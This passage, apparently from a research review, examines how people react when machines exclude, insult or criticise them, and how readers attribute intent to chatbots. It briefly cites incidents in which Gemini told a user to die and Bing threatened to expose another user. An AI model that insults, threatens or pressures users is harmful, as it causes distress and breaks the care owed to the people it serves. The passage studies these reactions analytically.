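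The newspaper comparison works less well for a language model. A reader annoyed by an article can be angry at its author, but no programmer wrote "Please die" for Reddy or knew that Gemini would produce it. Someone looking for a person to blame would find a company that failed to prevent the message, but nobody who meant it for Reddy. The programmer explanation is therefore less plausible for chatbots than it was for the Stanford tutor, because a person had written all of the tutor's sentences in advance.

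### The failed replication

Researchers built on the politeness experiment for nearly three decades before Heyselaar, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, published what the paper calls the first direct replication. It followed the original procedure, using the experimenters' scripts and the 20 facts from the published appendices. Heyselaar left out the original study's group that gave ratings on paper, because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness.

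| | Original experiment | Heyselaar's replication |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two computer conditions | about 20 | 132 |
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on a different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings on the same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of ratings on a different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The difference between the two groups had disappeared. Their averages were only 0.03 standard deviations apart (d = −0.03), in the opposite direction to the one politeness predicts. The original figures imply a gap of roughly 1.5 standard deviations. A sample of 132 can't rule out a small effect, of perhaps a third of a standard deviation, but it does rule out one anywhere near as large as the original.

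Heyselaar concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors, and that the effect may belong only to new technology. In the early 1990s, few people had used a computer that praised itself or prompted them for feedback. Even the experienced Stanford participants mostly used computers for email and word processing. Students in 2022 had grown up with software that constantly prompts them for ratings.

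Heyselaar acknowledges some limits. The original model of computer could not be obtained, so the experiment used a modern one. It tested only politeness, so the studies of reciprocity, teams and stereotypes still need to be replicated. Participants today may also assume all computers are connected. If they thought the first computer could see what they typed into the second, they may have been polite to the first whichever one they were using.

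The scores slightly support that last possibility. Both groups in 2022 gave ratings close to those of the polite group in the original experiment, not the franker one. If people had simply stopped being polite, one might have expected both averages to fall towards 4.5. But Dutch students in 2022 may be more or less generous raters in general than the Stanford students were, so the comparison is only suggestive.

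The original result may also have been too large. An experiment with ten people per group can detect only a very big difference, and when such a small study succeeds, it is often partly luck. However, Reeves and Nass report the same pattern with a paper questionnaire and with voices. We can't tell from the replication whether people have changed or the first estimate was wrong, because it measured one group at one time.

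### Is it novelty?

Some studies find that reactions to machines fade. Heyselaar cites experiments in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In Croes and Antheunis (2021), people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and rated their relationship with it as they went. They began with enthusiasm, but their ratings of intimacy, believability and likability fell with each conversation.

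However, enthusiasm for new things can't by itself explain the politeness experiment, because the computer was equally new to both groups and excitement about it should have raised both ratings equally. The novelty explanation requires a more specific effect of unfamiliarity. For example, people who are unsure what kind of thing a talking computer is might fall back on the rules for talking to a person. This is plausible, but Heyselaar did not measure how familiar the participants were with such machines, or how they thought of them.

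Other findings don't fit the novelty explanation well. Carolus and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were polite to smartphones, which were already familiar by then. Kim and Lim (2019) found that users of a smartphone assistant did not trust it at first but came to trust it over two months. Johnson and colleagues found in 2004 that people with more computer experience reacted more warmly to a computer's flattery, the opposite of what the novelty explanation predicts. Familiarity changes how people respond to machines, but it does not always weaken the response.

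### Two revisions of the theory

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, had already proposed a different role for experience. By their figures, the share of American households that owned a computer rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016. They argue that people have had enough practice to develop scripts specifically for machines, and now apply these as mindlessly as they once applied their scripts for people. Someone who doesn't say "please" when telling a voice assistant to stop may just be following the usual script for voice assistants.

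The idea can explain both the original result and Heyselaar's, because a student in 2022 might have an automatic routine for filling in feedback forms that doesn't include courtesy. It also suggests that some studies found no CASA effects because participants were deliberately treating the machine as a machine, which few studies checked. But the idea can fit almost any outcome unless researchers first establish what people's scripts for machines contain. Gambino and colleagues describe that as the next step.

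Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, concentrate on the machine's features. They distinguish between primary cues, any one of which should be enough to cause a social response, and weaker secondary cues. A face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape are primary. Language is secondary because its effect depends on how the machine uses it. Warm, informal wording and self-reference tend to produce stronger reactions than formal prose.

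Lombard and Xu also say that the ability to respond to the user should be enough on its own to produce social responses. Chatbots are best at responding, so this ranking doesn't necessarily mean that one without a voice or face has little social force. The high ranking for the human voice is also hard to reconcile with the politeness experiment, in which a voice had no more effect than plain text.

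Lombard and Xu allow for both mindless reactions and deliberate ones, such as naming a beloved car. They expect mindless reactions mainly where a machine has many strong cues, and deliberate ones where it has few. They also cite evidence that reactions to machines are not always as smooth as the mindlessness account implies. In a 2011 study by Fischer and colleagues, some participants laughed when a robot greeted them, apparently because they noticed how odd this was.

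The revised theory is harder to refute than the original. Its first proposition is that every media technology has at least some potential to evoke a social response, and Lombard and Xu argue that even a hammer is slightly social. If people treat a machine differently from a person, the theory can explain that too, since people also treat strangers differently from friends. Gambino and colleagues draw a narrower boundary, remarking that googly eyes on a stapler would not make it a plausible conversation partner.

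### Scripts against expectations

Lew and Walther (2022), in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, tested the script idea against expectancy violations theory, using a machine closer to today's chatbots. If people apply human scripts to chatbots, they should judge the same behaviour the same way whether it comes from a person or a chatbot. Expectancy violations theory predicts that people react most strongly to behaviour they did not expect from that source.

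The 97 people in a pilot survey expected a human salesperson to tailor replies to them more than a chatbot would (5.8 against 4.3 on a 7-point scale), but expected the chatbot to be slightly faster. So if the rival theory is right, people should give an attentive chatbot more credit than an equally attentive human, and blame a slow chatbot more than a slow human.

In the main experiment, 258 people watched a customer chat with a shoe shop's representative, "Ro". Half the versions introduced Ro as an employee and half as a chatbot, but the words were the same. Ro took either 8 or 40 seconds to reply, and either referred to details the customer had mentioned, such as a move to Singapore and a shoe size of 10E, or gave more general answers.

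Fast replies that used the details made Ro seem more competent, trustworthy and caring than any other combination. The label made no detectable difference to these judgements, which fits the script theory. But the label did affect how much people liked Ro, which neither theory had predicted. They gave the supposed human 4.1 out of 7 for social attraction and the supposed chatbot 3.3, however fast or attentive Ro was.

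Participants only watched someone else's conversation, and it was about shoes, so the result is at best a rough guide to a hostile exchange. It suggests that people may judge what a chatbot says much as they judge what a person says, while caring less about the chatbot as company. How people judge what it says could matter more for a threat, because the accurate details in Bing's reply to von Hagen could make a threat believable even to somebody who would never think of Bing as a friend.

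### What this implies for chatbots

The machine in Heyselaar's 2022 study, which did not elicit politeness, followed a fixed script, avoided the word "I" and said the same things to everybody. A modern chatbot refers to itself, answers the particular question, returns to what the user wrote earlier and can express sympathy or annoyance. Nass and Moon's account and Lombard and Xu's both imply that these features should encourage a social response. Heyselaar's result therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to chatbots, and Heyselaar accepts that people may still respond socially to them while they are new.

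It predicts that this will pass, possibly within a generation. But a chatbot can become familiar without its cues becoming any weaker, and the experiments on desktop computers can't show whether familiarity or the cues will have the stronger effect. Early CASA research also offers little guidance on long exchanges. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) observed that most of it relied on questionnaires and on behaviour other than conversation.

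More recent work has moved on from the desktop computer, though not always to language models. *How human are our machines?* (2025), a University of Amsterdam dissertation, examines how far CASA still applies to modern social robots. In *CASA renovations*, Ratan, Jang and colleagues (2025) examined how a humanlike figure that represents a technology, but is separate from it, affects attitudes to that technology. Chatbots raise a similar question because users meet a named character, such as Claude or Sydney, and don't see the model that produces the character's words.

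An updated politeness experiment would have to define what counts as a different machine. In 1994 it was another computer across the room. Today a user can open a new chat, switch to a rival company's chatbot or fill in a separate web form, and may think of any of these as the same listener or a different one. Researchers could compare the ratings that daily and infrequent chatbot users give in each place. If novelty explains the politeness, the infrequent users' ratings should differ more from place to place. If the cues explain it, a chatbot that says "I" and remembers the conversation should produce a difference in both groups, while an impersonal one should not.

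Even a clear result would concern ordinary conversation, which does not make people familiar with a chatbot's threats. Someone who has asked a chatbot for help a thousand times may have a well-practised script for requests, mistakes and bland apologies, but none for a personal attack. If the chatbot attacks them, they may have only the script for attacks by people. Reddy, interrupted in the middle of his homework, was in roughly this position.

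## What happens when a machine excludes, insults or rejects people

Since the early 2000s, psychologists and roboticists have run experiments in which a machine ignores, criticises or rejects participants. These slights are far milder than the message Reddy received, but they give some idea of how people react when a machine treats them badly.

### A game of catch

Cyberball is a game of catch on a computer screen. The participant controls one figure and a program controls the other two or more, though the participant normally believes that strangers elsewhere control them. When the ball arrives, the participant clicks on the figure who should get it next. Included players receive an equal share of the throws. Excluded players get the ball once or twice at the start, then watch the others throw it to each other until the game ends, without being told why.

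A questionnaire then measures four needs that Kipling Williams, the psychologist who devised the game, considers fundamental: belonging, self-esteem, control and "meaningful existence", the sense that one's presence matters. Typical items are "I feel poorly accepted" and "I feel non-existent". *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball experiments, with 11,869 participants in total, and found an average effect of more than 1.4 standard deviations, which means that the typical excluded player is worse off than about nine in ten of the included ones.

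Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tested whether exclusion would still hurt under conditions meant to weaken its effect. In their first experiment, some participants believed they were playing against a computer and others believed they were playing against people. Exclusion affected both groups similarly. In the second experiment, they also told some participants that the other players, human or computer, were following instructions about where to throw. A player following a script hasn't chosen to ignore anyone, so these participants had no reason to take the exclusion personally, but they found it about as unpleasant as before. According to Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019), in *Mobile Health Interventions*, excluded players felt angrier than included ones and scored lower on all four needs, even when they knew they were playing against a computer that was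 following a script.

Zadro and colleagues took this as evidence of a "very primitive and automatic" sensitivity to exclusion. The evolutionary argument is that people came to detect exclusion too readily because being cut off from the group was once so dangerous that a false alarm did less harm than a missed warning. On this view, people feel excluded before their knowledge that the other player is a program can prevent it.

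Calling the first reaction to exclusion "automatic" may be too strong. Williams's theory predicts that circumstances make little difference to this reaction and matter more once the person has had time to think, but Hartgerink and colleagues found that circumstances could alter responses at both the first measurement and the last. They also found no sign that the effect of exclusion shrank as more time passed before the last measurement, though this was still within one laboratory session and can't show how people felt the next day.

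The questionnaire answers may also partly reflect facts about the game. Someone who spends it watching other players throw a ball really has lost control, and could truthfully report this even if the cause were a broken mouse. This would make the scores of people who blamed a computer more similar to those of people who blamed strangers. Grekin and colleagues observe that social reactions to computers are usually weaker than reactions to people, so the near-equal scores in Zadro's experiments are unusual.

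### Exclusion by robots

In *Excluded by Robots*, Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021) moved the game from the screen to a table. Their two robots had no faces or voices. One looked like a desk lamp and the other was a ball that rolled on a dome, and both turned to follow the game. A magnet on an arm hidden under the table moved a real ball between the players. The 36 participants, all young adults, pressed one of two buttons to throw the ball to a robot. Each game had 39 throws and lasted about five minutes. Participants received four of the throws in the exclusion group, 13 in the inclusion group and 29 in the over-inclusion group.

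The 12 excluded people reported a worse mood than the included ones and less control, belonging and meaningful existence. Their self-esteem was not significantly lower. Based on the published statistics, exclusion accounted for about 80% of the variation in control scores, 56% for meaningful existence and 51% for belonging. The figure for control may be highest because the control question partly describes the game, but that doesn't explain the meaningful existence result as well, since that question asked about feeling non-existent.

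Participants might have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, so Erel and colleagues added a task in which people decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People usually recognise negative words more slowly than neutral ones, unless the words relate to something they have just experienced. Included players were slower to recognise words such as "invisible" than neutral words, but excluded players were not. This result is hard to fake, and it suggests that exclusion was on the excluded players' minds, though it doesn't show how much it hurt them.

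In interviews, 11 of the 12 excluded people described being left out. One, who had waved at the robots to teach them to take turns, thought "maybe something is wrong with me". Seven were struck that a machine could make them feel anything. One of them tried to convince herself that these were only robots and that everything was rational, "but I noticed that I was feeling things". O'Brien described much the same experience after Bing insulted him.

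Nobody in the experiment played with human partners, so it can't show whether exclusion by a lamp hurts as much as exclusion by people. It does show that a machine can make someone feel unwanted without language or a human shape. In *Beyond Attention* (2025), another experiment on exclusion by a robot, whether people felt excluded mattered for the effect on their needs, but not for changes in mood.

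Robots can also reject people in words. In an earlier experiment described by Erel and colleagues, a robot told some participants after a game of Connect 4 that it didn't want to play with them again. They reported lower self-esteem than players it hadn't rejected. The lamp and the dome had no such effect, possibly because an explicit rejection seems to judge the person, while a missed throw could have many explanations. But the two experiments differed in too many ways to settle this. People have also felt excluded when robots spoke in a "robot language", according to *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023).

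The damage can spread to relations between people. In another experiment that Erel and colleagues cite, a robotic arm handed blocks to two people building a tower together. When the arm gave one person more blocks than the other, the pairs built shorter towers and were less satisfied with their teamwork.

### Pepper's insults

Roth, Reig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested the effect of a robot's remarks in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019). Forty people each played 35 rounds of a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. Half of them heard encouraging comments, such as "I have to say you are a great player," and the other half heard discouraging ones, such as "I have to say you are a terrible player." The comments were unrelated to how well anyone played, and players didn't see their results until the end, so they couldn't check whether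 Pepper was right.

In each round, the player chose one of eight gates. For each gate, the screen showed the reward *R* if it was unguarded, the penalty *Y* if it was guarded, and the probability *g* that a guard was there. On average, a gate is worth *R*(1 − *g*) − *gY*. A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a 25% chance of a guard is worth 5 points. A perfectly rational player would always choose the gate with the highest average value.

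Real players don't always choose the best gate, so Roth and colleagues used a model in which players are more likely to choose better gates. The chance of choosing a gate worth *U* points is proportional to *e* raised to the power λ*U*. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more often the player chooses the best gate. They estimated λ at 0.58 for the encouraged group and 0.51 for the discouraged group. When two gates differed by one point, encouraged players were about 1.8 times as likely to choose the better gate as the worse one, and discouraged players about 1.7 times.

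Roth and colleagues conclude that discouragement made people play less rationally, but the evidence is weak because the gap is small and they report no significance test for it. A smaller group also played a second session, in which Pepper switched from encouraging to discouraging or the reverse. The people who began with the discouraging robot played more rationally than the others both in the first session (0.39 against 0.23) and after the switch (0.49 against 0.30). Differences between individual players evidently mattered more than what Pepper said. Discouraged players also beat the robot about as often as encouraged ones (16 of 20 against 15 of 20).

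There is stronger evidence for the effects on feelings. Discouraged players were in a worse mood afterwards (*p* = 0.037), enjoyed the activity less (*p* = 0.008) and found the robot, Pepper, much less cheerful. They did not feel significantly less in control. One said Pepper "kept making me doubt myself". Another disliked some of the remarks but said, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it". Twelve people, eight of them in the discouraged group, thought Pepper was partly trying to distract them.

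The experiment had no silent robot and no human opponent, so the difference in mood could come from the praise as much as the insults, and a person making the same remarks might have had a larger effect. The way a robot moves may also be enough to affect people. In *Effects of gentle and rude vitality forms in social robots*, 29 people did three tasks at once beside a robot that moved either gently or rudely. They showed more positive emotion and did better at two of the tasks when the robot moved gently.

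### Unfair offers and a failed job interview

The ultimatum game gives people a chance to respond to bad treatment. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse a small share when they consider it unfair, even though refusing costs them money. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people refused fewer very unequal offers when they believed that a computer had made them.

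The result shows that people retaliate less against machines, but it doesn't establish whether unfairness from a computer bothers them less. Refusing an offer also punishes whoever made it, and losing eight dollars doesn't matter to a computer. A person could be just as annoyed with the computer and still take the money, because refusing it would punish nobody.

Aharoni and Fridlund measured feelings and outward behaviour separately. Forty students answered ten recorded questions in a mock job interview. They all heard the same voice, distorted so that it could plausibly belong to a person or a machine. The researchers told half the students that the interviewer was a person on a poor internet connection, and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent program. Afterwards, the interviewer told each student whether they had got the job, which the researchers had decided in advance.

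The earlier finding that students made more effort with the supposed human came from a hidden camera. Students filled awkward silences during about 47% of the questions when they thought the interviewer was human and 28% when they thought it was a computer, and smiled during 13% and 8%. But what they thought the interviewer was had no detectable effect on how they felt after the decision. Rejected students were less excited and enthusiastic than successful ones in both groups, and they liked the interviewer less.

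The experiment had only about ten students for each combination of label and decision, so it could easily have missed a real difference in feeling. Rejected students also reported little anger, averaging 1.9 on a 7-point scale after the "human" interview and 1.3 after the "computer" one, so neither group was angry enough for the label to matter much. Students rejected by the computer rated it as slightly less intelligent and less objective, but this result was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, it suggests that people can defend themselves against a machine's bad opinion by judging the machine to be unintelligent.

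### Criticism from AI and from managers

Two studies from 2026 compare criticism from AI with criticism from a manager. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review. Everyone read the same review, which praised them for meeting deadlines and told them to pay more attention to joint discussions and communication. One group learned that their supervisor wrote all feedback personally, a second that the supervisor sent out AI-generated feedback unchanged, a third that AI had polished the supervisor's words, and a fourth that the supervisor had checked feedback written by AI.

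The table gives the average ratings for the first two groups. Most use a 7-point scale where higher means a better reaction, except for rumination, where higher means more brooding. Closeness uses a 5-point scale. The last column shows how much of the variation across all four groups the source explained.

| Reaction | Supervisor wrote it | AI wrote it | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the feedback would feel | 4.76 | 3.86 | 8% |
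| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 4.43 | 14% |
| Openness to asking the supervisor for help | 5.31 | 3.43 | 17% |
| Commitment to the organisation | 4.57 | 3.46 | 16% |
| Relationship with the supervisor | 4.69 | 3.23 | 21% |
| Expected performance | 5.19 | 4.29 | 10% |
| Motivation | 4.79 | 3.66 | 13% |
| Closeness to the person giving feedback | 2.89 | 1.67 | 24% |
| Rumination during the day | 3.64 | 3.45 | 1% |

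AI feedback did worse on every measure except rumination, where the small difference was not significant. People expected to brood about as much over the machine's comments as over the supervisor's. This is relevant to hostile messages because Reddy and Roose both described distress that outlasted the conversation. Only 64% of participants correctly remembered who had written their feedback. Among those who did, the other effects were mostly larger, but there was still no effect on rumination.

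The largest effects concerned the supervisor, who in the AI version had neither written nor edited the employee's review. Participants may have resented this neglect more than the machine's opinion. When AI had only polished the supervisor's own words, participants' reactions did not differ significantly from those to a wholly human review. A stranger's chatbot has no supervisor behind it, so these results don't show how much a recipient would resent the chatbot itself.

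*Shame or Anger?* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined purely negative feedback. In the first study, 265 employees in China read about a fictional worker who had fallen short of expectations and was criticized by either a leader or an AI evaluation system. Participants then rated how ashamed and how angry the worker would feel, each on a 5-point scale.

Participants expected criticism from AI to cause less shame than criticism from a leader (2.88 against 3.57) and slightly more anger (2.25 against 2.05). These averages imply a large effect for shame, about 0.89, and a small one for anger, about 0.27. The paper prints effect sizes of 0.78 and 0.76, but those figures match the standard deviations of the two groups combined. Even with AI as the critic, the average anger rating was below the middle of the scale, so participants mostly doubted that Chen Yu would be angry at all.

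Liao and colleagues suggest that a leader's criticism is a social judgement by someone whose opinion affects a person's standing, whereas people see an AI's criticism as impersonal, rigid and impossible to argue with. Their second study, a survey of 659 employees at nine companies, is consistent with the idea that AI criticism provokes anger. Employees who received more negative feedback from AI reported more anger (*r* = 0.33), and this link was stronger among people who distrusted algorithms. However, the survey can't establish whether the criticism or the anger came first, and angry employees may remember more criticism.

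Marót and colleagues' participants predicted their own reactions to an imaginary review, and Liao and colleagues' participants predicted someone else's. Nobody in either experiment was actually criticised. The excluded players in Erel's experiment were surprised by their own feelings, so people may be poor at predicting how a machine's words will affect them and may wrongly expect to shrug off a chatbot's insult.

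### What persists and what weakens

The reactions that weaken when people know the source is a machine all involve another person. People smile to please someone, feel ashamed in front of someone and refuse an unfair offer partly to punish someone, so these reactions have much less purpose when nobody is there. The reactions that seem to persist, such as feeling left out, being disappointed by a rejection and going over criticism afterwards, don't need an audience. Anger doesn't fit neatly into either group, as it was slightly higher in response to AI criticism in Liao's scenario but did not detectably differ in the mock interview.

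Experiments found clear differences in shame, smiling and retaliation when the source was a machine rather than a person. The evidence that the hurt persists is weaker because it consists largely of failures to find a difference, some of them in small samples. Knowing that the source is a machine could therefore reduce the hurt modestly without these experiments detecting it. It probably does not remove the hurt altogether, because Zadro's and Erel's participants knew and still felt excluded.

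This suggests that people's behaviour may be a poor guide to how they feel about a hostile message. A user who closes the window without complaining may look indifferent, but people also make less effort to answer back when they think nobody is listening.

### The missing experiments on threats

These machines ignored people, called them bad players or found fault with their work, but none of them threatened anyone. *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?* describes the experiment that comes closest to a threatening machine, by Spatola and colleagues. Participants did a Stroop task, which typically involves naming the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells, such as "red" printed in blue. They first did the task alone, then repeated it, some of them with a humanoid robot beside them to monitor their performance. The robot had earlier treated some of these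 people well and others badly.

People whom the robot had treated badly were less distracted by the words than people it had treated well or people working unmonitored. One interpretation is that an unpleasant machine puts people on their guard, which narrows their attention to the task. The researchers called the robot "threatening", but it was only unpleasant and did not threaten harm, and better concentration on coloured words is weak evidence of how someone would react to a message telling them to die.

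Ethics rules partly explain the gap. Researchers generally need a committee's approval for experiments on people, and convincing a participant that a machine is about to expose their secrets or hurt them would be hard to justify. Even the milder studies take precautions. Erel and colleagues explained the experiment to the excluded players afterwards, invited them to try the friendlier versions of the game and checked that they left in a good mood. *Towards Affect-Adaptive Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a plan for research on social anxiety, proposes that a robot become rejecting or judgemental partway through a conversation and return to neutral before it ends. Hartgerink and colleagues consider it unethical to study the effects of prolonged exclusion in a laboratory.

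Results about slights may not apply to threats. Unlike an insult or a missed throw, a threat concerns something that hasn't happened yet, so the recipient has to judge whether the machine could do it. Knowing that the source is a machine might therefore matter more for a threat, since a chatbot without tools can't carry one out. It might matter less if the recipient doesn't know what the system can access. None of the robot or workplace studies measured fear directly. Students in the mock interview reported how anxious they felt, and the study found no effect of the label, but nothing in the interview was frightening.

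Researchers could study threats more directly without threatening anyone. They could show volunteers a saved exchange, such as Reddy's or von Hagen's, vary whether the sender appears to be a person or a chatbot, and ask how frightened the recipient must have been. The volunteers would be guessing, which is also a weakness of the workplace scenarios. Interviews with people who have received such messages would avoid the guesswork, but the people who come forward are likely to be those who were most upset.

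## How people read intent into a hostile message

Readers who sense that something behind a hostile message wants to hurt them have supplied that intent themselves, because the message contains only words. They can do this whether or not language models have intentions. People form similar impressions of cars, office computers and even triangles. Psychologists have studied how this happens since the 1940s, mostly with harmless objects.

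### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining what a complex system does. The physical stance explains behaviour by its causes, the design stance by what the system is for, and the intentional stance by what the system believes and wants. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies all three to language models. Each can account for the message in which Gemini told Vidhay Reddy to die. On the physical stance, Gemini calculated probabilities for the next word and picked some unlikely ones. On the design stance, a homework helper malfunctioned, which is roughly what Google implied by calling the reply "non-sensical". On the intentional stance, Gemini despised Reddy and wanted him dead.

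Dennett meant the intentional stance as a method of prediction. In his instructions, which the psychologist Adam Waytz (2013) quotes in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, you treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For most chess players, "it wants to protect its queen" is a better guide to a chess program's next move than the program's code would be, and they can use it without deciding whether the program really wants anything.

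The choice of stance therefore affects what a reader expects next. A reader who thinks Gemini malfunctioned has reason to expect an ordinary answer, while one who thinks it hates them has reason to expect more abuse.

People often take the intentional stance without choosing to. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of shapes moving around a screen and asked what was happening. As Waytz recounts, all but one described a human drama in which the shapes had motives and feelings. Heider later explained that viewers who see only movement find the film a "chaos of juxtaposed items", and that it becomes a story when they attribute motives to the shapes.

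### What kind of mind a threat requires

People see more of a mind in some things than in others. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked about 2,000 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on 18 mental capacities. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences. Agency is the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, pain and rage. People gave the robot a moderate amount of agency and very little experience.

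The distinction matters for hostile output because different messages seem to require different kinds of mind. Blackmail requires a sender that can plan and act but needn't feel anything, while contempt seems to require feeling. Someone who thinks of chatbots as clever and cold, like the robot in the survey, might therefore find it easier to believe Bing's threat to expose Marvin von Hagen than to believe that Gemini hated Reddy. No experiment has tested this.

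The reader's needs may also affect which dimension they notice. Waytz (2011) proposes in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* that people who want control focus more on agency, while people who want company focus more on experience.

### Three reasons to see a mind

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published the best-known theory of anthropomorphism in 2007. It identifies three factors that make people more likely to anthropomorphize a thing, one of which is how readily the thing reminds them of human beings. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which restates the theory for robots, lists a human shape, voice and gestures among the features that remind people of humans. A text chatbot has none of these, but it writes fluently in a style learned from people.

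Another factor is the wish to understand, predict and control events, which psychologists call effectance motivation. People know a great deal about human motives, and they can use that knowledge to reason about an unfamiliar thing if they treat it as a person. The last factor is the wish for company, or sociality motivation.

Waytz argues that people see minds in things only when something prompts them to, whereas the philosopher David Hume suggested that they see minds everywhere. This could explain how a student might use Gemini as a tool for months and then suddenly feel that it had turned on him. According to the theory's restatement for robots, people anthropomorphise more when they are anxious about an unpredictable agent and when predicting its behaviour seems important. A message telling someone to die plausibly creates both conditions, although the theory's supporters developed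 it with much milder cases in mind.

### Unpredictable devices

The review *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) uses a car to illustrate effectance motivation. The car seems mindless while it does what the driver asks, but it might seem to have a mind of its own if it lurches forward during braking.

Waytz and five colleagues tested this idea in six experiments in 2010. *Object Thinking* (2012), a programmer's summary of their paper, describes the designs in detail. In the first experiment, people whose computers gave them more trouble were more likely to say the computer had a mind of its own or seemed to have beliefs and desires. This was only a correlation, and people who already saw their computers as wilful may have remembered more faults.

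In the second experiment, everyone read about the same gadgets, but the descriptions differed. Each gadget did the same thing in both versions, but one version made it sound as if the user controlled this behaviour and the other as if the user didn't. People rated the less controllable version higher for having intentions, free will and consciousness.

The fourth experiment provided better evidence of cause and effect. Participants asked a robot yes-or-no questions. For one group it answered "yes" and "no" equally often, for another it mostly said "yes", and for a third it mostly said "no". Participants then rated the robot on qualities such as free will, desires and consciousness, using a five-point scale from "Not at all" to "Extremely". The robot seemed less predictable and scored higher when its answers were evenly mixed. In the fifth experiment, participants watched a robot start a task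 and guessed what it would do next. Those who could earn a dollar for each correct guess saw more mind in the robot than those who were not paid.

The sixth experiment tested whether attributing a mind to something satisfies the wish to understand it. Participants watched films of a puppy, a humanoid robot, a moving alarm clock and animated shapes, then described two of them as if they were people and the other two objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described as people. Waytz adds that nobody knows whether they could actually predict them better. Someone who decides that a chatbot hates them may likewise feel that they have made sense of its message, even if the explanation is wrong.

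Other researchers have found similar effects. In a study that Waytz cites, people described marbles that a magnet was moving. Those who controlled the magnet rarely attributed intentions to the marbles, while those without control did so significantly more often.

None of these objects was hostile, and the scores are relative, so one gadget can score higher than another while both stay close to "not at all". The robot was also unpredictable in a simple way, very different from a chatbot that is helpful for an hour and then writes a vicious paragraph. Stojnšek's *Into the Mind of AI* (2025) announced an experiment on whether a chatbot's unpredictability and a user's loneliness make people humanise the chatbot, but it reported no results.

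### Bad luck and blame

People also look for someone behind a bad event. Carey Morewedge tested this in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009). In the first experiment, participants played the ultimatum game and then judged whether the partner who proposed the split was a human or a computer. They were more likely to say "human" after an unusually bad offer than after an unusually good one.

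Morewedge repeated the experiment with human partners who had no financial stake in the game and found the same pattern. This counts against the simpler explanation that participants took a mean offer as evidence of a human because people are greedy and computers aren't. In two further experiments, participants gambled with equal odds of winning and losing. When they lost, they were more likely to suspect that another person, who had nothing to gain, had influenced the outcome. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, this happened whether they had expected to win or to lose, so surprise alone can't explain it.

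In the ultimatum game, participants judged whether an offer came from a human with intentions or a computer without any, and a bad offer made them more likely to choose the human. The experiments didn't measure whether people see intent in the computer itself, although Carnegie Mellon University quotes Morewedge's comment that people who lose an important file seem prone to believe "their computer is out to get them". The closest parallel to the experiment in the Gemini case may be the people on Reddit who suspected that a user had manipulated the chatbot, because they blamed a person rather than attributing intent to the program.

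The effect could be stronger for an insult than for a lost gamble, because an insult normally comes from someone, while a lost gamble contains no sign of who caused it.

### How much mind people see in chatbots

According to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 67% of 300 US residents in one survey attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) reports that only one in five American adults said yes when asked in 2023 whether any AI systems were already sentient. The figures are compatible, since "some level" can mean very little. Neither figure measures how many people think a chatbot could mean them harm, because something can be conscious without being malicious.

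Chen and colleagues asked about intentions directly, as one of 40 mental capacities that people rated on a seven-point scale. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. The videos had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator, but one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than any other group. The researchers found the same result nine months later with 604 people.

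The machine video explained how a language model generates text, but it didn't detectably lower people's ratings of the model's mental capacities. In the second study, it made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. A short lesson may therefore make users more careful with a chatbot's factual claims without changing how much of a mind they think it has. But no chatbot had just insulted the people in either study, and ratings made in a calm moment may differ from a first reaction.

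To study longer relationships, Yun and colleagues built a chatbot called Day and asked 22 adults to talk to it for about a month. On average, each person held nine sessions and exchanged 168 messages. All of them had agreed to talk to an AI that imitated human behaviour, but they didn't know about its two conversational strategies. Day either kept returning to a subject to explore it in depth or "got bored" and switched topics without warning.

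Half of the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One felt pushed by its constant questions, and participants saw its sudden changes of topic as attempts to take over the conversation. But eight people found it fake or scripted when Day returned to old subjects. These results broadly fit the earlier experiments on unpredictability, since participants saw a will behind surprising turns but a program behind familiar ones. Persistence is harder to interpret because it could suggest either a will or a program.

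Participants who sensed an agenda were partly right, because one language model wrote goals for the conversation before each session and another wrote replies to advance them. The researchers revealed this at the end, along with the system's profile of each person. All 22 participants then saw their conversations differently, but people still said that Day, the chatbot, "wanted depth" or "decided to move on".

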